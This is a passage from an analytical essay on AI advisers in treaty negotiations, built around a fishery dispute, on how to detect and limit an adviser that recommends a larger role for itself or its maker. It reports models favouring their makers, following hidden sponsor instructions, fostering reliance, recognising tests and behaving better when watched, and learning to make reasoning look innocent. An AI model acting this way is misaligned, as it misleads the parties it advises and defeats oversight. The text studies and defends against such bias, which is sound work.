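In games run by Zhu and colleagues, when the adviser was available, players asked for help with 55% of their offers but only 29% of their decisions to accept or decline. Over the three rounds of a game, they kept asking for help with offers at about the same rate but asked less and less for help with accepting or declining. An offer takes more thought than a yes or no, so the players seem to have kept using the help where it was most useful and used it less elsewhere. Those who trusted AI more beforehand also used it more. None of this resembles the steady climb in Oberman's model, but a game of nine turns is far too short to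 rule out such a climb.

Evidence that negotiators are losing their skills is much thinner. The AI Negotiation Forum, a network of practitioners and researchers, asks what happens to "human judgement, critical reflexion and negotiation experience" as AI becomes part of professional practice. It ran a worldwide survey in October and November 2026, ahead of an online meeting on 10 January 2027. Until such results are available, the available figures come from other kinds of work. In GoTo's *Pulse of Work in 2026 Study*, which covered 2,500 employees and IT leaders, half of the employees said they relied too much on AI, and 39% said it was making them less intelligent. GoTo sells communications and IT products to businesses, and its survey collected opinions but did not test abilities. People can feel less capable while performing as well as ever, and they are at least as likely to perform worse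 without feeling less capable.

To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to take the AI away after long use and compare the users with similar people who never had it. Zhu and colleagues could not do this because every participant had AI help available in all three games. The difference would probably take months to appear.

The best evidence on encouragement by the adviser itself is indirect. Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval for conversations in which Claude risked taking over a user's decisions. In Bergen and Kraus's studies, students' trust rose significantly with the flattering version but not with the blunter one. But negotiators can approve of an adviser and trust it without relying on it, for example if they enjoy its compliments and still recalculate the quota. A direct test would give two groups equally accurate advice, one with flattery and one without,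 and count how often each group followed the advice when it was wrong.

Hale and colleagues mention two other causes of excessive reliance, drawn from a review of research. Users may keep trusting a system that did well at first even after it begins to fail, and the system's explanations for its advice may lead them to rely on it too much. Both are a problem for designers of an honest adviser, because a careful user would also look for early success and clear reasons.

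The three causes can reinforce one another. Suppose the two fishing states start using an adviser because its forecasts of the cod stock are better than their own. It praises their judgement and leaves out its calculations, so their scientists check its work less and less, and after some years both states stop replacing the scientists who retire. In the original example, a yearly human commission was worth 104 to the states, a fixed quota 100 and an AI-run allocation 98. Without good scientists, nobody in either government could set a quota well, so the commission might be worth only 95 and the fixed quota 96. The AI-run allocation, still worth 98, would then be the best option.

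Even an adviser with no interest in its own role would now recommend the AI-run allocation, so the recommendation is not self-serving. But the states are 6 points worse off than they were with their scientists and the commission, and examining the final recommendation would not show why. The loss came from advice given years earlier, in conversations about cod forecasts where a larger role for AI never came up.

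## How could a self-serving recommendation be detected?

A self-serving recommendation depends on the adviser's gain, so the most direct check is to remove that gain and ask again. Unlike a human adviser, who would remember the first question, a language model can start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so a tester can give it the same dispute hundreds of times and change only who would profit.

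### Building a paired test

The tester writes one briefing on the fishery dispute, giving the value, cost and accuracy of the fixed quota (A), the yearly human commission (B) and the standing allocation (C). At the original values of 104 for B and 98 for C, most models would probably pick B because its value is higher, so the tester raises C to 104 to make the choice close.

The tester then makes four versions of the briefing, which differ only in who would run C:

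- the adviser's own model
- a rival firm's model
- a panel of human experts
- a fixed formula that anyone could apply to the yearly fish survey

Each run is a new conversation, with the same hidden instructions as the product the states would use. The tester shuffles the order of the options, in case the model favours whichever comes first, and decides in advance what counts as recommending C. The tester then compares how often the adviser recommends C when its own model would run C with how often it does so when a rival's model would. If the rates are 60% and 50%, the difference is 10 percentage points.

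A few dozen runs could easily produce such a difference by chance. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of runs that each version needs:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

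| True rates of recommending C | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | about 93 |
| 60% and 50% | about 390 |
| 55% and 50% | about 1,570 |
| 52% and 50% | about 9,800 |

Some audits have used far fewer runs. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands models recommend, five runs per question would detect even a large difference less than a quarter of the time.

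The tester will compare the adviser's own model with three alternatives, and each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this. The strictest such correction raises the number of runs needed from 390 to about 520.

All these runs would still use a single briefing. To learn how the adviser behaves in negotiations generally, the tester needs briefings on many disputes, such as those over rivers, transit routes or debts. Answers to the same briefing tend to resemble each other, so counting each as separate evidence would make the result look too certain. The tester should treat the difference for each dispute as one observation. The tester would learn more about the adviser from forty disputes with ten runs per version than from one dispute with 400.

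### Testing the test

Changing the operator also changes the wording, which can itself change a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave a model 919 medical cases. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, and rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%. When they added this kind of baseline to an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant.

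This problem affects the fishery test less than it affects a count of changed answers, because random changes in both directions mostly cancel out. But one phrase could still push every run the same way, so the tester should phrase each version in several ways and check how much the rate changes when only the phrasing is different.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adapts three further checks from laboratory measurement. The first is to compare two batches of runs from the same version, which should differ only by chance. The second is to create a bias of known strength and see whether the test detects it. Kaplan trained models on medical advice, a chosen share of which was harmful. For the fishery test, it would be simpler to instruct the adviser to favour its own service. The third is to report how large a bias the test could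 have missed. With 390 runs per version and rates near 50%, a measured difference of zero is still consistent with a true difference of about 7 percentage points in either direction.

Kaplan also found that turning on a model's reasoning can hide the effects of harmful training advice. Some of the test questions offered the model more resources or a larger role than its task needed. When Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, reasoned in writing before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Operators sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so the tester should run the briefings with reasoning on and with it off.

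### What each comparison can reveal

A swap between firms can reveal loyalty to a maker, but it misses a preference for AI that all models share. An adviser with that preference would recommend a rival's system just as readily as its own. This is a realistic concern, since all 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested overrated AI jobs and AI degrees. Only the versions without AI would expose it. These invented rates show what the tester might see:

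| Adviser's tendency | Own model | Rival's model | Human panel | Fixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Favours its maker | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Favours AI in general | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Favours elaborate arrangements | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

Real results will be harder to interpret, because the adviser may rate the rival's product as worse and may be right. The tester can check this by giving the same briefings to the rival's model. If both advisers prefer the same system, the more likely explanation is that system's reputation, whereas if each prefers its own maker's system, it is loyalty to the maker. A further version of the test, in which a public body runs the adviser's own model without a fee, would separate the effect of the owner's profit from that of the model's name.

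The comparison with a human panel is harder to interpret because the adviser may not believe a briefing that gives the panel the same cost and accuracy as the AI system. Panels are often slower and more expensive. In separate runs, the tester can ask what the adviser thinks C is worth under each operator. If those estimates are equal and the recommendation still changes, disbelief cannot be the reason. If the adviser values C more under AI, a test of choices can't show whether that view is accurate, so the tester has to find out another way.

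### When the larger role is the right answer

A reviewer who suspects every proposal for an AI monitor will reject some good advice. To measure how often, the tester adds disputes in which C is worth 110 under every operator. An unbiased adviser should nearly always recommend C in these disputes, and the tester records what share of those recommendations the reviewer wrongly calls self-serving. The same disputes also reveal whether an adviser overcorrects. If it recommends the commission because its own model would run C, the states lose 6 points.

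The tester can also estimate *w*, the weight an adviser puts on its own role, by varying the value of C. With the original role figures of 10 for C and 1 for the commission, the adviser switches to C when C's value reaches 104 − 9*w*. Suppose it switches at 104 when a rival would run C but at 101 when its own model would. Its *w* is then one third, and it would give up as much as 3 points of the states' joint value for the larger role.

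The paired test can also flag unbiased advisers. Suppose 10 of 100 advisers favour their own models strongly enough for the test to catch 80% of them. The test would flag 8 of those 10, but by chance it would also flag about 2 of the 90 unbiased advisers as favouring their own models. About one in five of the flagged advisers would therefore be unbiased. Testing the flagged advisers again on new disputes would clear most of the unbiased ones.

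### What a test of choices misses

The briefing lists the options and their values, but in real talks the adviser often provides both. An adviser could pass the paired test and still leave out the fixed quota or overstate what its own system would achieve.

To catch omissions, each state's officials can draw on earlier fishery treaties to list the workable options before they see the adviser's list. Suppose they list eight options, four of which need no further AI, and the adviser's list omits three of those four but none of the others. If the three omissions were random, this would happen about 7% of the time, so a single list is weak evidence. If the same thing happened in a second dispute, the probability of both results occurring by chance would be about 0.5%.

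A second model is a poor source for the independent list of options, because the models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested included AI in most of their own lists. Even with a good list, the states have to judge whether an option the adviser left out was any good.

A paired test can also detect omissions. The tester asks for an open list of options, tells the adviser in half of the runs that its maker sells treaty monitoring, and compares how often the fixed quota appears in each half. This kind of comparison showed that Claude cited certain papers more often when a job offer came from Anthropic.

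**Inflated forecasts.** Reviewers can record the forecasts behind the advice and score them later. Overestimating every option by the same percentage leaves the ranking unchanged, so they need to check whether the adviser's errors are larger, and in a flattering direction, for options that would give it more work. Trabelsi and colleagues measured this by keeping the sign of each error and comparing AI cases with closely matched others. They couldn't use a simple percentage error because some of the actual figures were zero, so they added one to both the forecast and the outcome before comparing them. The same adjustment would suit forecasts of illegal fishing, since many months will have no breaches.

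The states can't score forecasts about the options they reject, but they can score forecasts that don't depend on their choice, such as next spring's cod stock or the performance of a similar monitor elsewhere. They can also compare the adviser's forecasts with each other before any outcome is known. If the adviser predicts a 3% error for its own system and a 5% error for a rival's with an identical record, at least one of the figures is unjustified.

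An AI adviser's small pushes for a larger role can add up over months, even if every message passes a check. The states can track their reliance on the adviser by recording how often negotiators accept its advice unchanged, how often they recalculate its figures, and how many clauses give an AI system a task. Reliance may also rise because the advice is good, so the states can hold exercises with old data, plant a few errors in the advice, and count how many the negotiators catch. If negotiators accept more advice and also miss more of the planted errors, they are checking the advice less carefully.

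The adviser may also change, because providers update models without renaming them. The states should repeat the paired test regularly and compare each result with the first one. Suppose the adviser's preference for its own model grows by one percentage point a month. With 390 runs a month in that version, a comparison with the previous month would indicate a change about 6% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected if nothing had changed. After ten months, a comparison with the first month would have about an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

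### Asking the adviser itself

The states could ask the adviser whether its stake affected its advice, or what it would have recommended without one. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and compared two models' answers with their answers without that information.

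Asking a model what it would have decided without the information moved its answers further from those it gave when it actually lacked the information. For GPT-4.1, the average gap grew from 3.85 to 9.24 in log-odds. Giving the model a redacted version of the question in the same conversation did not solve the problem either. Putting the redacted question to a fresh copy that had never received the information worked reliably.

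The states can do the same by asking a fresh copy for advice without naming who would run C. But the description may still reveal the operator. When GPT-4.1 redacted the questions itself, it left gendered pronouns in up to a third of them, so a person should check the briefing. Hiding the firm's name also would not remove any general preference for AI unless the briefing also hid that C is an AI system.

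Reading the adviser's written reasoning helps mainly when the reasoning contains an admission. Betley and colleagues had a second model read the reasoning from their donation task, with all numbers blanked out, and judge whether the donation had influenced the estimate. The second model hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it missed much of the influence on recent Claude models, whose reasoning mostly contained claims of honesty. In Kaplan's experiment, the model trained on harmful advice behaved about as well in its reasoning as in its answers, so reading the reasoning would have revealed little.

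Punishing a model for suspicious reasoning can make self-serving recommendations harder to detect. Kaplan cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model kept misbehaving but learned to make its reasoning look innocent.

### Asking a second model

A second model's opinion is worth less than it seems if both models make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right 91 to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

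Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The three leading models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, while ten votes from smaller models, with a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5. Mixing large and small models gave more independent evidence, but on one dataset the three leading models alone had the most accurate majority vote.

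These figures concern general questions, not treaties. Models that share a preference for AI could agree even more strongly on whether a treaty needs an AI monitor. A second model from the adviser's own maker is an especially poor choice for checking its advice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models acting as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

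A second model is more useful for work that the states can verify, such as finding an arithmetic error or an earlier treaty that the adviser overlooked. They can judge how far to trust its overall judgement by first testing it on disputes with a known right answer, including ones where C is worth 110.

### If the adviser recognises the test

An adviser that behaves better when somebody is checking could pass a paired test and still favour itself in real negotiations. Models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether conversations came from a test or from real use. Given one conversation of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

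Li and colleagues asked the models, so these figures show what models can recognise when prompted, not what they notice unprompted. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the situation as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning in every condition. But a model can detect something without mentioning it in its reasoning. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models.

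The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In Kaplan's experiments, the questions that looked most like tests revealed as much change as the others. But in Betley and colleagues' donation task, the note announcing an evaluation almost eliminated the bias of Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A paired test that the adviser recognises could therefore miss a real bias.

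In a paired test, each conversation contains only one version of the briefing, so nothing in it shows that the tester is comparing operators. But a neat list of options worth 100, 104 and 104 would still look artificial. A better test would start from the states' real correspondence, with its digressions and untidy figures, and change only the operator.

The tester can also repeat the runs with a note telling the adviser that it is being tested. If the bias shrinks, the adviser probably did not treat the unannounced runs as a test, so those runs are the better guide to real talks. If the bias stays the same, the adviser either ignores such cues or had already recognised the test.

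### Why one negotiation seldom settles the matter

Suppose the adviser recommended that its own model run C, and after the talks one state suspects self-interest. The state reruns the final briefing several hundred times and finds that the adviser recommends C in 60% of runs when its own model would run it and in 50% when a rival's would. This is good evidence that the adviser is biased. But in about 50 of every 60 cases where it recommends C with its own model, it would have recommended C anyway, so the chance that its stake made the difference in the actual talks is only about one in six. Even if the rates were 90% and 50%, that chance would be 44%.

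The rerun may also leave out much of what happened. Real talks last for months, and the final briefing may rest on forecasts and lists of options that the adviser supplied earlier. If those already favoured C, an unbiased adviser would recommend it too, and the rerun would not reveal the bias. The negotiators would also have asked different questions if the early advice had been different. By the time anyone becomes suspicious, the provider may have replaced the model.

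A single case is easier to settle when the cause is in writing. If the operator's hidden instructions told the adviser to recommend the company's monitoring service, the state could delete that sentence and rerun the briefing several times. If the adviser almost never recommended C in the reruns, the instruction was very probably the cause.

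## Which arrangements would weaken the incentive?

It is hard to prove after the talks that an adviser served its own interests, so the two fishing states would do better to ensure beforehand that the adviser has little to gain or that biased advice would do little damage.

### Separating advice from the job it creates

A separation rule bars whoever advises on the settlement from running anything the settlement creates. The adviser can't win the monitoring contract, so it gains nothing from that contract by recommending a monitor.

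American accounting moved towards such a rule after a series of scandals. By 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, as Cain recounts in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation on conflicts of interest. A firm that wanted to keep a client's consulting work had a reason to avoid a critical audit. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, responded in 2000 by requiring audit firms to disclose what each client paid them and for what. A year later the energy company Enron went bankrupt. It had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars, and its auditor had neither corrected nor exposed this.

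The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 went beyond disclosure. According to the SEC's *Commission Adopts Rules Strengthening Auditor Independence*, the act lists nine services, including bookkeeping, that impair an auditor's independence if it sells them to a company it audits. A committee of the client's board must also approve in advance every service the auditor provides.

Auditors may not keep the books of companies they audit, because they would then be checking their own work. An AI system that runs the cod allocation and then advises on whether to renew it would also be checking its own work, so a separation rule for the fishery treaty should cover advice on renewal as well as on the original terms.

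The rules for human mediators are looser. Under the Model Standards of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, a mediator who discloses a conflict of interest may usually continue if all parties agree. If the conflict might reasonably be viewed as undermining the integrity of the mediation, the mediator must withdraw even if the parties object. Afterward, the mediator must not form a relationship with a participant that would raise questions about the mediation's integrity. The standards set no waiting period, but under them a mediator should consider how much time has passed and what services the mediator would provide. The standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them.

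Lawyers who mediate also have a duty, set out in the American Bar Association's Opinion 518, not to mislead the parties. Advocates may exaggerate somewhat in negotiations, but the New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* explains that mediators may not, because parties rely on their neutrality. A lawyer-mediator would therefore find it harder than a salesperson to justify overstating the need for a monitor.

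These rules apply to people, and even the guidance on AI in dispute resolution that UMass Amherst (2026) announced in April is for the judges, lawyers, mediators and arbitrators who use the tools. The two states would therefore have to write separation into their contract with the vendor. The contract should also cover the vendor's sister companies and other firms' products built on the same model, since an adviser could favour those too.

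Separation hurts the states when the adviser's own company is the best operator. Suppose its system would be worth 110 to the states, the next best operator's 107, and the human commission 104. Barring the adviser's company then loses the states 3. In other disputes, the AI-run allocation is worth only 98, so the states lose 6 if they follow a self-serving recommendation instead of choosing the commission. Suppose also that the adviser would otherwise recommend its own system every time, and that separation would make it honest. Separation then benefits the states as long as the AI-run allocation is the right choice in fewer than two thirds of disputes.

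### Paying the same whatever the adviser recommends

*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment that shows how much pay can affect advice. One participant chose between two dice lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average, with advice from a second participant. 93% of advisers recommended the better lottery when their reward was the same whatever happened, but about 85% recommended the worse one when they were rewarded only if the other person chose it.

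Under the Model Standards, a mediator should not accept a fee that depends on the result of the mediation or the amount of the settlement. A vendor that mediates for free in the hope of winning a paid monitoring contract is in effect working for such a fee. Charging a flat fee for the advice doesn't remove the incentive if the vendor can still win the contract, so a rule on pay also needs a rule separating the roles of mediator and monitor.

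Britain has applied the principle to financial advice since the start of 2013. Advisers on retail investments must charge their clients directly and cannot take commission on new sales from the companies whose products they recommend. The ban removed an obvious reason to recommend one product over another, but it also made the price of advice visible, and people with small savings often won't pay it. Poorer states might likewise prefer a free adviser with a stake in its own recommendations to an independent one that charges.

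Changing what a vendor earns doesn't necessarily change what its model recommends. *Just Ask for a Table* varied the commission that a booking site earned on sponsored flights. Raising it from 1% to 20% changed how often GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, recommended those flights by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model was told to favour sponsors and did so mainly when the customer could afford to pay. To stop the model favouring sponsors, a vendor that gave up its commission would also have to delete that instruction.

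Models can be very sensitive to a stake that their instructions spell out. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models play Crawford and Sobel's game of biased advice. Each model reported a number between 0 and 1 to a listener, and its instructions stated how far above the true number its target for the listener's choice was. When that amount was zero, every model reported the number exactly. When it was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports overstated the number by between 0.008 and 0.012. Setting the stake to zero therefore removed the bias completely, at least in a game where the instructions stated the stake as a number.

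### Disclosing the stake

Disclosure is popular because it lets advisers keep their other business. The classic evidence against relying on it comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). In its experiment, students played either advisers, who could examine a jar of coins closely, or estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. All estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one group with this conflict, estimators saw a note disclosing it below the advice.

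The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation gives the results in detail:

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Gap between suggestion and estimator's answer | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
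| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, but the gap between those suggestions and the estimators' answers grew by only about $2.50. Cain and colleagues propose that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect estimators to discount the advice, and because they feel less guilty about misleading somebody who has been warned. Estimators find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it.

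Cain acknowledges a weakness in the experiment. People generally underestimated the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and discounting it could make an estimate worse. A second study therefore used the sale prices of local houses, which advisers judged fairly well, and kept the same pairs together for four rounds. Clients discounted the advice more, but disclosure again tended to lower their earnings. In a later direct replication, advisers with a conflict again gave more biased advice after disclosure. Clients' estimates changed little, but the combined results of the two studies showed that clients were financially worse off.

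Other experiments give mixed evidence on how general the effect is. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers did not regard deception as more acceptable when the other person knew about their interests. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, clients rated advisers and could use the ratings to choose one. Advisers who wanted to be chosen systematically exaggerated only after the researchers disclosed the conflict of interest. Sah found that disclosure improved advice where professional norms put the client first and worsened it where they favoured self-interest.

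Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A model that picked up a preference in training is unlikely to look like a deliberate liar, so the more encouraging results may have little bearing on it.

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In the lottery experiment, 52% of people followed the advice to take the worse lottery when they didn't know about the adviser's reward, but 81% did when the adviser told them about it. Those who were told trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable about depriving the adviser of the reward. In follow-up experiments, 84% complied when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person and 52% when somebody else disclosed it. Letting people reconsider after the adviser had left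 lowered compliance from 88% to 50%.

People may feel less embarrassed about refusing a chatbot, but admitting a bias could still make its advice more persuasive, an effect Sah describes with surgeons. Among men with early prostate cancer, 71% of those whose surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery chose surgery, compared with 26% of the others. In a randomised experiment with videos, the difference was smaller (74% against 65%), and it arose because the admission made the surgeon seem more expert. A model that says it may be inclined to favour AI monitoring could likewise seem well informed about it.

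The timing of disclosure matters too. In a field experiment at the Cleveland Clinic, patients received a letter about their doctor's financial ties to industry before their appointment. Many remembered the letter, but their trust in the doctor did not change and they kept their appointments. Changing doctors is hard when one is ill, and replacing an adviser halfway through peace talks would be harder. The two states should therefore ask somebody other than the vendor for a list of its interests before they hire it, and discuss the system's advice without the system present. A vendor that knows it will have to disclose a stake may also avoid acquiring one, as human advisers did in another of Sah's experiments.

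The models in the study by Hasani Balyani and colleagues were easier to correct than Cain's advisers, because they only added their stake to the true number. A listener who knew the stake could have subtracted it and recovered the truth. But no listener in that game replied, so the models received no feedback showing that anybody was discounting their reports. They can also use a subtler strategy. When the researchers told reasoning models how many ranges the theory predicts, the models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model. A vendor could presumably prompt its adviser in the same way.

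### Limits written into the agreement

The states can also limit what an adviser gains by limiting how long its role lasts. If an unneeded allocation system costs them 6 a year, a ten-year contract costs 60 and a three-year contract costs 18. The shorter contract also gives the vendor less to gain from a self-serving recommendation, provided that renewal isn't automatic. If the contract continues unless somebody objects, the vendor can expect to keep it through inertia. The states can avoid this by having the contract end unless both ask to renew it, so that the vendor has to convince both of them again.

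An end date protects the states only if they still have an alternative when it arrives. If they have stopped replacing their fisheries scientists, renewing the contract may be the best choice left. The treaty could require each state to keep a small team that sets a trial quota every year without the system. These teams would need funding for work that the states may never use, and finance ministries tend to cut such budgets first.

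End dates can also weaken a monitor that the parties need. Walter found that outside guarantees matter in civil wars because one side has to disarm first. If the monitoring expires on a known date, the other side can wait until then to cheat. If renewal requires both sides' consent, the side that plans to cheat can end the monitoring by refusing. The parties can reduce this risk by guaranteeing the monitoring for a long term but appointing each operator for a short one. For example, a treaty could guarantee monitoring for twenty years and have the states choose a new operator every three years, with the old one staying until its successor is ready. By contrast, the American-owned company that will develop the transit route through Armenia has rights for 49 years, so the long-term role stays with one operator.

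The states need a different remedy for an adviser that leaves out the plain fixed quota. They could agree at the outset that every set of proposals must include one that needs no further AI. The adviser might then include a weak version that nobody would choose, so officials from the two states should write that option themselves. This is probably the easiest protection to adopt, since it takes a few days of work and nobody has to choose the result.

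The states could apply the caps on reliance and regular resets examined in an earlier section by allowing the adviser to draft no more than a fifth of the clauses, or by starting each round of talks with a system that has no memory of the last. Oberman points out that both measures make the adviser less useful, because a cap restricts good advice along with bad, and a reset discards knowledge of the dispute that may have taken months to build. The people who enforce a cap may also use AI advisers, and could come to see the cap as a needless obstacle.

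### Rules that developers set for their models

Some of the rules that AI companies publish for their models bear directly on an adviser's role. Besides the rules on the companies' own commercial interests discussed earlier, Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) prohibits Claude from encouraging people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest, and OpenAI's Model Spec rules out the model's self-preservation as an aim in itself. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (September 2026) ranks human control above a model's autonomy and requires models to accept being shut down. At publication, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

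These rules leave much of the fishery problem unsolved. The constitution allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and two states might well endorse a good AI-run allocation. The model still has to judge whether they need one, and a bias would affect that judgement. A duty to accept shutdown would help the states end the system's service, but it would not stop the system from recommending a ten-year contract.

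A written rule is also no evidence that a model follows it. Claude models favoured Anthropic in several tasks by Betley and colleagues, despite the constitution's rule against privileging the company's interests. In the game run by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, models added their stake to the true number whether the instructions stressed honesty or told them to maximise their payoff. The change in instructions made almost no difference, perhaps because both versions described the payoff.

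Operator instructions had more effect on flight recommendations. In *Just Ask for a Table*, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials by default and in 26% when the operator told it to consider only the customer's interest. That reduction is useful, but the instruction did not eliminate sponsored recommendations.

### Verified hardware and comparison tables

After the states test an adviser, find it fair and start the talks, the vendor could switch to another model or add a sentence to the hidden instructions, and the states might never notice. A trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip, is designed to prevent this. It keeps data secret even from the company running the server, and it can issue a cryptographic certificate showing which code ran. Both states could submit their confidential limits, let a mediating model look for a possible deal, and have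 the system delete everything if the model found none.

The certificate does not show that the code is impartial. A model that overrates AI monitors will still do so inside the sealed area, and the certificate will correctly show that nobody has altered it. Verified hardware is useful mainly because it lets the states confirm that the model that mediates is the same one that passed the paired test. For this to work, the certificate has to cover the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its hidden instructions, and the program that runs them. The states must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and a vendor may be unwilling to submit its best model to such an arrangement. The chip also cannot verify the catch data that a state enters.

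A much easier measure requires only a sentence from the user. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short additions to a customer's request for a flight. The model's hidden instructions favoured sponsored airlines throughout, and the figures show how often it recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the customer added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
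| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table also included instructions on how to choose. The instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight worked almost as well on its own, so the table itself may account for only a small part of the effect. Asking the model to be independent, which a worried negotiator might try first, was the least effective.

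Treaty options are harder to compare in a table than flights. The experiment supplied both flights and their prices, whereas an adviser in real talks may choose the options and estimate what each is worth. It could inflate the figures for its own system or leave out the fixed quota. A table would be more useful to the states if they chose the rows and columns themselves, took the figures from their own officials where possible, and agreed in advance how to weigh cost against accuracy. One column should show who would be paid under each option, and for how long.

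People under pressure may not take even this small precaution. In another of the experiments, the hidden instructions promoted payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and the user was in financial distress. Both OpenAI models mentioned the lenders in all 200 trials. A government that needs a ceasefire by morning is under similar pressure, so it would be safer to agree on the format of the advice before a crisis.

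### If the bias comes from training

Many of these arrangements assume that somebody profits from a larger role for the adviser. A model could also favour its maker, or AI in general, because of what it learned in training, even if nobody earned anything from the advice. The arrangements would then perform differently:

| Arrangement | Model favours its maker | Model favours AI in general |
|---|---|---|
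| Barring the adviser's company from the job | Works, if the ban covers everything built on its models | Fails, because the model can recommend another company's AI |
| Flat pay | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Disclosure | Works only if somebody has measured the bias | Works only if somebody has measured the bias |
| End dates and an option without AI | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |
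| Developers' rules | Help only if training makes the model follow them | Help only if they cover AI in general |
| Verified hardware | Preserves the bias | Preserves the bias |
| Comparison table | Untested | Untested |

Paying the vendor a flat fee might still help over time. A vendor that earns nothing from extra use has less reason to keep the version of its model that gets used most, so later versions might be less biased. But this would come too late for states that are already negotiating.

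The states could extend separation to deal with an adviser's general preference for AI. The adviser would describe the work that the treaty requires, such as counting the catch once a month to within 5%, but would not recommend who should do it. Officials from both states would then invite bids from AI companies, human inspectors and anybody else who could meet the standard. The adviser could still give AI companies an advantage by specifying hourly counts that only an AI system could deliver, so the officials would have to ask what each requirement is for.

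If a paired test has measured the bias, the states can also correct for it. In the earlier example, the adviser recommended an AI-run allocation worth at least 104 if a rival would run it, but at least 101 if its own model would. The states could therefore subtract 3 from the value of the adviser's own system before asking for a recommendation. The adviser would then correctly reject a system worth 102, which the briefing would list as 99, but would still recommend one worth 110, listed as 107. The correction works only while the model stays the same, and the states could use a certificate from verified hardware to detect a change.
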